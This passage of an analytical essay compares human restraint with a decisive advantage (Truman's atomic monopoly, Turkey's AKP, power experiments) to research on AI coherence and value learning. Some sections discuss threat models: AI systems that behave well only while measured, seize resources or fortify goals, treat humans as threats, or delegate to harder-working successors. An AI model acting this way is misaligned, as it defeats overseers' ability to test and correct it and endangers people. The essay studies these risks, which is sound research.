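The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. According to Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019), the United States had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could get two bombs ready per day, so preparing the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When a new commander ordered a practice attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

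The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and the Western allies could muster about ten in Europe. American officials estimated that the Soviets could overrun the continent in about six months. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will to fight. The American atomic monopoly therefore removed the risk of atomic retaliation, but the United States still risked losing Western Europe if it attacked.

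In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg attributed American caution in 1950 and 1951 largely to military weakness, and argued that the government became more willing to risk a wider war as its arsenal grew. He also found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in the government until late 1954. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs. In September of that year President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. He never started one, and by the end of 1954 official policy ruled out preventive war. But the Soviets had their own bombs by then and could have devastated Western Europe, so his restraint doesn't show what a government would do without such limits either.

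The Office of Net Assessment study raises a good objection to explanations based on weakness. The United States had few bombs in 1947 because the Truman administration had not spent enough to build more, and it had a small army because it had sent most of its soldiers home. A government determined to keep its monopoly would have done neither. However, American experts overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb, so officials may have thought they had time. Voters also wanted the soldiers back, which was an outside limit on the government.

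Avey adds that the Soviets were careful not to give the United States a reason to attack. They withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946, dropped their demands on Turkey, and accepted Truman's refusal to let them occupy part of Japan. In 1948 they blockaded the western part of Berlin but did not invade it. If Avey is right, the Americans' restraint was never tested very hard. But he has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the possibility of an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade.

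### Truman's scruples

Quester's explanation, in Blackwell's summary, is that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment study also gives Americans' moral aversion to starting wars as the most important reason. *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper from April 1950, several months after the monopoly ended, offers some support for this. It rejects preventive war partly on practical grounds, since an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviets to surrender and they could still take most of Europe and Asia. It also says that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive." Because the paper was secret, these scruples were probably sincere, but they were also easier to act on when an attack seemed unlikely to work.

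The best evidence of scruples concerns Truman himself. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) argues that he hated the bomb and was determined never to use it again. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) reports that he told his cabinet the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible." He then gave custody of the bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

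In July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to hand the atomic bombs over to the military. All the service chiefs supported the request. Truman refused, saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it was used to kill women, children and unarmed people. Not all his officials agreed. *Hiroshima and the origins of the nuclear taboo* (Tannenwald, 2009) quotes Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington as saying that losing a war because of humanitarian objections to the bomb would be a terrible disservice to civilization.

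Truman's scruples had limits. In September 1948 he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary. During the Korean War he transferred a few bombs to military custody. Ross (2026), reviewing Wellerstein's book, describes the transfer as part of an unspoken bargain for the military's support when Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur. Truman also tolerated some killing of civilians. A single conventional raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and conventional raids on Japan continued after he stopped the atomic ones.

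Truman was a reluctant leader who held back some of his subordinates, whereas in the Moscow coup reluctant subordinates had held back their leaders. Until about 1948, a shortage of bombs would probably have ruled out a preventive war even if Truman had wanted one. His values seem more important than the shortage in explaining why he didn't threaten the Soviets or rush to build enough bombs to make a threat credible, since a president with Symington's views might have done both.

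### What the public would accept

Public disgust probably did not restrain Truman much. Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons developed only in the 1950s, partly through protest movements, the United Nations and Soviet propaganda. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

That taboo may still be weak. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran that resembled the situation in 1945. Sixty percent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers (Stanford News, 2017). More than 40% were willing to kill 100,000 Iranians to avoid a peace that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a spiritual figurehead (War on the Rocks). Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion would probably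 not seriously constrain a president in wartime (Stanford FSI, *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*).

What people say in a survey may differ from what they would support in a real war. The survey's imaginary war also begins with an Iranian attack on an American ship, so it shows that many Americans would accept mass killing once somebody else had started a war. Quester claims that they would not start one. Both could be true, in which case the public's restraint depends heavily on who seems to have attacked first.

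### Why an organization might not use a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the American monopoly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered what an agent would do with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. He thought a human organization with such an advantage might not use it, for several reasons.

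Its preferences may level off. Suppose a country controls 50% of the world's resources and could start a war that it has a 70% chance of winning. Victory would give it 100%, and defeat would leave it with 10%. A government that always wants more should attack, because the war gives it 73% on average. A government that doesn't care about anything beyond 60% counts victory as only 60. For that government the war is worth 45 on average, so it prefers to keep its 50. (The numbers are an illustration.)

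The organization may also use decision rules that do not maximize anything. It might settle for a good-enough result, as Simon thought managers do, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits. Truman's attitude to starting a nuclear war looks like such a refusal. Bostrom also noted that people often act out a role instead of pursuing an objective, and many Americans thought their country's role was to fight only after being attacked.

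Restraint may also survive because of poor internal coordination. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 could seize power from the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could turn on the other 15. Anyone invited to join should worry about ending up among the losers, so even people who would gain at first may prefer to keep the old rules.

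Bostrom's remaining reasons for restraint were uncertainty and the sacrifices a takeover would require, and more power should weaken these most directly. Having 1,000 bombs instead of 50 makes victory more certain and reduces the sacrifices it requires, but it doesn't make a government that is content with 60% want more. Bostrom warned that an advanced AI might lack most of his reasons for restraint.

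### Parties that moderated under pressure

Nobody can rerun the 1940s with a different president. Political parties offer more cases, because many radical parties have moderated while stronger institutions were watching them, and a few later overcame those institutions. Political scientists call the idea that taking part in normal politics makes radicals milder the inclusion-moderation hypothesis. It combines several processes:

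1. The party drops some of its demands so that the state won't ban it.
2. It drops others to win votes outside its original following.
3. Its leaders form alliances and get used to bargaining.
4. Eventually, its members come to believe in the milder program.

The first two processes change only what the party does, whereas the fourth changes what its members value. As with the two drug companies, outsiders can't tell which kind of change has occurred until the pressure is gone.

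Jillian Schwedler's *Faith in Moderation* (2006) compared Islamist parties in Jordan and Yemen that competed in elections. She found that the Jordanian party became more tolerant of other views and the Yemeni one did not, so taking part in elections isn't enough by itself to change a party's beliefs. But neither party ever controlled its government, so the comparison doesn't show whether moderation lasts once the limits on a party are lifted.

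Turkey's Justice and Development Party (AKP) gained control. Its founders came from Islamist parties. The Constitutional Court had banned two of those parties, in 1998 and 2001, and the army had pushed an Islamist prime minister out of office in 1997. The AKP's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had served four months in prison for reciting a poem at a rally. The new party called itself conservative and democratic, promised to seek European Union membership, and won the 2002 election.

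| Period | Main limits | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2007 | The army, the courts, a secular president and the EU | Reduced the army's political role, finished abolishing the death penalty, began talks to join the EU |
| 2007–2011 | The army and courts, both weakening | Allowed more Kurdish broadcasting, but imposed a huge tax fine on a critical media company |
| 2011–2016 | Elections, protests and a former ally | Jailed many journalists, cracked down on protests, tightened control over judges |
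| Since 2016 | Elections on unequal terms, the economy | Dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, moved power to the president |

Turkey's army and courts nearly defeated the AKP. In 2007 the army hinted on its website that it might intervene to stop an AKP politician from becoming president. In 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to ban the party, one fewer than the law required. Power then shifted toward the government. Prosecutors put hundreds of officers on trial for plotting coups, partly on forged evidence. In a 2010 referendum, 58% of voters approved changes that gave the government more influence over the courts. In July 2011 the country's top military commander and the heads of the army, navy and air force left their posts.

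The party behaved much worse after it beat these opponents. Turkey jailed more journalists than any other country in 2012 and 2013, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. The research group Freedom House had long rated Turkey partly free, but rated it not free in its 2018 report. This is roughly what we would expect if the party had moderated only out of fear.

### Different readings of the AKP

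Some scholars think the AKP's moderation was mostly strategic. In 2006 İhsan Dağı argued that its leaders had adopted the language of human rights because it protected them from the army and courts and won them support abroad. Murat Somer argued in 2017 that the party had concentrated on taking over the state instead of making it more democratic. On this reading, the party's v was always low, at least for its opponents' rights.

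Karabekir Akkoyunlu and Kerem Öktem proposed almost the reverse in 2016, that insecurity made the AKP authoritarian because its leaders believed losing power could mean prison or worse. By then the party had faced mass protests, a corruption investigation that reached ministers' families, and an attack from its former ally, the religious movement of Fethullah Gülen. The failed coup of July 2016, which the government blamed on Gülen's followers, killed around 250 people. A party in that position is still constrained, and it may crack down out of fear.

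The timing is some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Journalists were already going to jail in large numbers before the 2013 protests, at a time when the party had just won its third election in a row and the army was weaker than it had been for decades. But memories of 2007 and 2008 were fresh, and leaders who have narrowly escaped a ban may not feel safe for years.

Berk Esen and Şebnem Gümüşçü emphasized money in 2021, arguing that the AKP had built a coalition of businesses that depended on government contracts and poor voters who depended on its welfare programs. Many of these supporters stood to lose a lot if the party lost an election, so it had strong reasons to make sure it didn't. This explanation is close to selectorate theory, and it doesn't require anyone to have hidden their beliefs in 2002.

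The people in charge also changed. Abdullah Gül, a founder who became president, left front-line politics in 2014. Ali Babacan, who had run economic policy, and Ahmet Davutoğlu, a former prime minister, quit the party in 2019. All three had disagreed with Erdoğan. If the more moderate founders leave while loyalists stay, the party's v can fall without anyone's values changing.

It is less clear that the AKP became more devoted to Islamism, the goal its critics feared most. It promoted religion. Enrollment in state religious schools grew from under 100,000 students in 2002 to more than a million, and in 2020 the government turned the Hagia Sophia museum back into a mosque. But the party did not introduce Islamic law, and it came to rely on a secular-minded nationalist party for its majority. Its leaders used their freedom mainly to stay in power. Like Michels's officials, they seem to have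 become more single-minded about the organization's survival than about its original program.

Turkey is a single case, and a notorious one. In Tunisia, the Islamist party Ennahda won the most seats in 2011 and gave up the government in early 2014 after long negotiations with its opponents. But it had never held a majority, and the Egyptian army had just overthrown an Islamist president, so it had good reason to be cautious. Belgium's Catholic Party is a better counterexample. Stathis Kalyvas wrote in 2000 that some Belgian Catholics in the 1870s wanted to scrap the liberal constitution, and that Church leaders silenced them. The party won a majority in 1884, kept it for thirty years, and left the constitution's basic freedoms in place. It promoted Catholic schools but never tried to end competitive elections. However, its rivals were still strong in the cities, so its restraint may not have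 come from conviction alone.

### Experiments on people with power

In experiments, researchers can assign power at random, which avoids the problem that ambitious people seek it out. Ana Guinote's *Power and Goal Pursuit* (2007) reports several small studies of this kind. People who felt powerful chose a course of action faster, persisted longer at difficult tasks and were quicker to take good opportunities. In the model, it is as if the gain from pushing the goal had increased. If that gain rises from 10x to 12x, both drug companies increase their intensity by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.30, with v and p unchanged.

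Powerful people can pursue their organization's goals. In 2006 Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park had volunteers play managers and told some that their organization's priority was people and others that it was output. The powerful managers paid more attention to their subordinates as individuals when that served the organization's goal. So power doesn't necessarily make people ignore others, at least during an experiment.

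Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) tested whether power brings out differences in people's values. They measured moral identity, which is how central traits such as fairness and compassion are to a person's sense of self. In a survey of 173 working adults, those who felt powerful reported more self-serving behavior at work if their moral identity was weak, and less if it was strong.

DeCelles and colleagues then asked 102 students to write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but the prize would be canceled if the group took too many. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5, and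 those with a strong one took about 5.5.

Power made decent people behave better in this study, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to put such people in charge. But each group had only about 50 students, even before they were divided by moral identity, and the students only wrote about remembered power rather than holding any. An earlier study had found that the same writing exercise made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view, but when a project called Many Labs 3 repeated that test in 2016 with more than 3,000 participants, it found no such effect. The replication didn't test DeCelles's claim, but it's a reason not to rely on a small study that uses the same exercise.

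Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) ran experiments that gave leaders real control over how much they and their followers were paid. Some options increased the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose those options more often when they had more followers, and also when they had more freedom in how to divide the money.

The second study had 240 participants and followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored well on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from being corrupted by power. This suggests that v can fall after a person gains power. The study also found the most corruption among powerful leaders with high testosterone, but this result needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

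Bendahan's results seem more informative than DeCelles's because the leaders in his study could actually take other people's money. His results also match what happened in many of the organizations described in earlier sections. If the group's official goal was to earn as much as possible together, powerful leaders pursued it less and served themselves more.

The results of these experiments may not apply to an army or a political party, because participants held power for only an hour or so, over strangers, with small sums at stake. A real organization also chooses its leaders, trains them and surrounds them with colleagues who may object, though those colleagues won't necessarily make it more restrained. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games where each side could cooperate or compete, and found that groups were generally more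 competitive. One likely reason is that members can tell themselves they are being greedy on behalf of their group.

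## Whether greater capability brings greater coherence

Many warnings about powerful agents assume that the more capable an agent is, the more consistently it pursues one goal. None of these experiments tested that assumption. An agent is coherent to the extent that its behavior can be explained as pursuing one consistent set of goals. A coherent agent need not be single-minded. Both drug companies in the first section are perfectly coherent, because each always picks the intensity that gives it the highest total, but the scrupulous one cares about a lot besides profit. So even if capability made organizations more coherent, they would become more single-minded only by settling on narrow goals.

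### From thermostats to maximizers

In the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, Katja Grace describes goal-directed systems as a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, followed by a cleverer thermostat that might also open and close the windows. The system at the far end seizes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, even if that means paying for research, influencing the culture or building a mining empire. That system is close to a utility maximizer, which gives every outcome a value and always takes the action it expects to produce the most value.

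No real system is fully coherent, because working out the best action in every situation would take too much computation. Grace thinks many useful systems could stay far from full coherence. A household robot might reliably tidy the house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without looking for new ways to tidy or taking every opportunity to do so. Similarly, an AI system working for Walmart might make forecasts and strategic plans, as a person trying to make Walmart profitable would, without ever trying to manipulate everybody's brains.

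Incoherent agents have a reason to change. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. But Grace points out that fixing one inconsistency may not help. Suppose an agent likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers apples to both, both to pears, and pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges no more than pears, its preferences among apples, bananas and pears are still circular. How quickly a given system would become coherent, if it ever did, is therefore a factual question.

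### Ranking sixty creatures, machines and organizations

In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, tried to test the assumption with a survey. He suspected that smarter agents are less coherent, or more of a "hot mess." He recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working toward one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

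1. Four people each wrote one list: machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known humans, and human institutions such as corporations, governments and nonprofits. Together the lists had 60 entries.
2. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence. The question was "How intelligent is this entity?", and the instructions told them to ignore how effectively the entity used its intelligence.
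3. Six other people ranked all 60 by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein worded this question in three ways. He asked how well trying to optimize a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fit a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior."

He put the entries in a random order for each person, didn't reveal his hypothesis, and asked each person to rank them for either intelligence or coherence, but not both. He then averaged the rankings. Organizations that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and the same was true of living creatures and machine learning models. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes the correlation for organizations as only moderate and mentions the US Congress as one of the least coherent.

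The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because we understand fewer of their actions. A large company could look incoherent to outsiders for the same reason.

The way organizations were chosen may also have created the correlation. In a LessWrong discussion of the survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter pointed out that people name notable organizations, and that intelligence and coherence both help an organization become notable. Suppose there are 100 organizations, 25 with each combination of smart or not and coherent or not, and nobody remembers the 25 that are neither. Of the remaining 75, half of the 50 smart organizations are coherent,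 while all 25 of the less smart ones are. Smart organizations would seem less coherent even though intelligence and coherence were unrelated among the original 100.

### Less coherent but more effective

Sohl-Dickstein also warned that an agent could become more effective while becoming less coherent. He estimated effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability times the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 and 80% coherence has an effectiveness of 8. An agent with a capability of 100 and 30% coherence has an effectiveness of 30. The second agent's coherence would have to fall below 8% before it became the less effective of the two. (The numbers are an illustration.)

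Several critics thought this undermined his conclusion that a superhuman AI was unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal. One commenter observed that amoebas may be far more coherent than humans, yet we kill them whenever we pour bleach down a drain. Lauro Langosco, quoted in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment. *Notes* also gives the hypothetical example of a Congress with the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. It would still be a mess, but it would probably manage to gather resources and protect itself.

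The critics are right that a more powerful agent can do more harm. In the example, the first agent puts 8 units of effort into its main goal and 2 into other activities, while the second puts in 30 and 70. Any of those 70 units may hurt someone, as the private trading of the East India Company's officers did in Bengal. But single-mindedness depends on the share of effort that goes to the main goal, which falls from 80% to 30%.

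Another commenter argued that competition favors intelligence multiplied by coherence, so brilliant but disorganized agents will lose to agents that have both. This seems plausible for firms with close rivals, but it applies less to a monopoly, which can survive a lot of internal confusion.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions of 11 rankers with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the average of all its attempts, so it reflects consistent mistakes. Variance is how widely single attempts scatter around that average. The measure they call error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

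Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose an AI agent writes a piece of software 30 times, and each version either passes a test (1) or fails it (0).

| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

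Error-incoherence describes what kind of errors an agent makes, not how many. The agent that nearly always succeeds has the highest error-incoherence because its few failures don't follow a pattern.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, picked because its answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt.

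The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because hard tasks take longer and produce more random slips.

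The effect of model size on consistency depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent as size increased. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed about the same or fell, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to copy a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

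Averaging several answers to the same question made o4-mini's errors more consistent, because variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Committees may steady an organization's decisions in the same way. But Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for real-world actions, which can't be undone and tried again.

### What the measure leaves out

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent by this definition. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies what the rock is supposed to achieve, but agreed about the broken model. A commenter added that the measure would penalize good play in games where the best strategy is to act randomly, such as rock-paper-scissors.

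The post also argued that the paper's summary overemphasized the cases where larger models were less coherent. One of the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency." In the revised summary on Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. That description seems fair, and an inconsistent relationship still counts against the idea that models automatically become more coherent as they get larger.

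A more basic limitation is that the measure covers only failures. An agent that achieves its goal 999 times in 1,000 and fails at random once has an error-incoherence close to 1, but most people would call it very coherent. If its developers gave it a bad goal, its successes would be the problem. Hägele and colleagues share this concern and expect that, when developers specify a goal badly, the resulting bias will come to account for most of the error as models improve.

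The two sides also disagree about whether a model's hidden aim would show up as bias. Sohl-Dickstein argues that it would, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody asked for. The post's author replied that the model could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it. That possibility is a good reason not to treat high error-incoherence as proof of safety.

### Newer models

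Hägele and colleagues tested models available in the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each model five times on every task. Accuracy rose a lot over the period, but reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. If so, part of this inconsistency is in how the models pursue a goal rather than in which goal they pursue.

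*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closer to testing how firmly an agent sticks to a goal. In its simulation, AI agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal when researchers pressed them to abandon it. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too.

Other studies measure the coherence of models' preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that circular preferences became rarer as models grew, dropping below 1% for the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence on new sets of choices.

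Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same statement. The table shows how often a model's choices followed the right order across all seven versions.

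| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. Time to reason made these four models more coherent but made another, GLM-4.5, less so. The test is strict, since one small reversal among seven versions counts as a failure, and most models' choices were in approximately the right order. *Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?* may both be right, because a model can rank a fixed list consistently without having values that extend sensibly to new cases.

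Some models may be better described as having several preference rankings, much as Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model tested had circular preferences more often than chance would explain. However, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found little sign of multiple rankings in five models' moral choices. A single ranking fit 60% of the sets of choices, and the share was highest for GPT-5.2, at 10 of 12 sets.

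Even a consistent ranking of preferences may not guide behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking correctly predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing, but the paper's subtitle refers to "A Utility-Behavior Gap." Companies may have a similar gap between their mission statements and their budgets.

### Measuring coherence in organizations

Sohl-Dickstein proposed an objective measure of an organization's incoherence: the fraction of a scarce resource, such as money, staff or time, that goes to activities not directly linked to its mission. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for a broad sample of organizations, so the claim that smarter ones are less coherent still rests on the survey.

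The measure would be difficult to apply. Sohl-Dickstein himself wasn't sure whether to count the time an organization spends on fundraising. The nonprofit hospitals in California that saved most of their new public money would look very coherent or very incoherent depending on whether saving counts as part of the mission.

The measure would also reflect single-mindedness more than coherence. A family firm that always gives half its profits to local schools has consistent goals, but the donations would lower its score. The measure is therefore more useful for studying whether power narrows an organization's goals. An investigator could track the fraction at the same companies before and after they lost their rivals, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with wages and plant closings.

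Without such data, we have only impressions. One commenter on the 2026 paper thought Google was less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it could do far more. The same is probably true of many companies that started with one product and a few founders, but growth also brings new owners, managers and lines of business, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from greater capability.

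## AI trained to imitate people

Today's language models get many of their goals from people. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it further on demonstrations and on ratings of its answers. Most of this material comes from people with ordinary power, who answer to bosses, customers and neighbors. They usually stop well short of pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences, so a model that copies them usually will too. But a model can copy what people do without learning why they do it.

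### What the examples could teach

Suppose a drug company trains an AI system on the decisions of thousands of pricing managers, most of whom charged $1,000 for treatments that patients would have bought for $4,000. The system could learn to value patients' welfare as well as profit, to hold back when somebody might punish it, or to do what managers usually do. The table shows how it would behave in each case, including in a job no manager has had, such as running every hospital and drug factory in a country.

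| What the system learned | Government can cap prices | Nobody can cap prices | A job no manager ever had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for patients | $1,000 | About $1,000 | Depends on how well its concern extends to new cases |
| Caution about punishment | $1,000 | $4,000 | Does whatever pays best |
| Habit | $1,000 | $1,000 | Unpredictable |

All three versions charge the same price while the government is watching, so no one can distinguish them by testing under those conditions. A real system would probably learn some mixture of the three.

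Another problem is that a very good imitator would learn how people's behavior changes with their circumstances. In experiments, for example, leaders took more for themselves when they had more discretion. Human writing also includes plenty about Leopold II and Mao. An AI system with nobody above it might do what people in that position have done.

### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

Even if an AI learns human values, such as concern for patients, those values may fail when conditions change. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, made this argument in 2018 by comparing people with machine learning systems. An image classifier can work well on photos like those in its training set but fail on unusual ones, or on photos subtly altered to fool it. Dai saw no reason to think human values were free of such weaknesses.

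One of his examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. It is unclear whether the player may switch the game off, or whether it matters that the player saved it first or that identical creatures are living in another copy. Instincts formed in ordinary life are little help with these questions. Dai also worried that an AI sincerely trying to help people could give them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or could invent persuasive but wrong moral arguments.

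People have some protection against this, because they can notice that a situation is strange, think it over, and instinctively reject a theory that implies they should kill. Dai replied that instinct and reasoning can both err in the same direction, especially when the conclusion is convenient. His comparison is only an analogy, and human reasoning has coped fairly well with conditions very different from those in which it evolved. Still, a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent with vastly more power.

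Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that leaving out a single part of human values could make the future worthless. Many of his readers concluded that extreme optimization for any slightly wrong goal would end about as badly as a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) asks whether, by the same reasoning, people whose values differ would be paperclippers to one another.

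Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians only want to reduce suffering. Today both might donate to the same hospital, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith thought a great many people would do far better than a paperclipper, but he pointed out that people currently get along partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what others would do as dictators. A commenter objected that if agents with different values were inherently dangerous, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. This is a good reason not to fear every difference in values, but newborns don't have enough power to overrule everyone else.

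### Whether learned values would be close enough

Katja Grace had already questioned the premise that small errors are disastrous. In the AI Impacts list, she compared learning values with learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom, but a system that learned from many examples probably wouldn't.

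In the model, once the penalties are gone, an AI that learned v = 14 instead of 15 chooses an intensity of 0.36 instead of 0.33, while an AI that learned v = 0 never stops. Grace expects training to produce the smaller kind of error. She also thinks people's values differ enough that an AI's values could fall within the human range without matching anyone's exactly.

Grace's analogy is strongest where training data are plentiful. A face generator is trained on a huge number of faces, but there are few examples of decent people using unlimited power well. Grace also acknowledges that a system might only pretend to share its trainers' values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. She notes that incentives keep even very bad people from doing much harm most of the time, though incentives would probably work less well on more capable AI. Some of the good behavior in the training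 data therefore comes from caution, and a system could copy it without acquiring anyone's values.

### Contented and lazy AI

Some people stop seeking more because they have enough, like the business owners Perrow described, who did not want to expand. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, reject the idea that an AI that learned contentment from such people would be safe however powerful it became. They do so in *Can the AI be satisfied*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

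They point out that a person wants only so much oxygen, but may go on wanting to improve the world for as long as there are easy ways to do it. Someone with both desires is never fully satisfied. Similarly, an AI with hundreds of goals would never be fully satisfied if it could always pursue one of them further. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more resources to make sure the car was red and to stop anyone from ever repainting it. A contented AI might also see humans as a threat, or destroy their environment while collecting the resources it needed.

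But an agent can always want more of something without being single-minded. Both drug companies in the model would always like more profit, but the scrupulous one stops at 0.33 because of what else it values. So the danger depends on how much the AI cares about people compared with its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees to show that a little concern may not be enough. Many humans care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood.

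In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its job. Perrow's owners could have hired ambitious managers, but those managers would have needed supervision and might have taken over the business. A sufficiently capable AI might find delegation much easier. A critic raised a similar objection to *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, a post in favor of giving AI several goals to balance. The critic imagined an AI that eats lunch while a helper it built puts an impenetrable fortress around a bin of paperclips. The reply was that this could happen, and that balanced goals are essential but not sufficient.

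### Choosing among the things people do

An AI might be safer if it stuck to things people actually do, whatever their reasons. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a proposal of this kind by the researcher Jessica Taylor, which she called a quantilizer. It works as follows:

1. Take the actions a person might choose in the situation, weighted by how likely a person is to choose each one.
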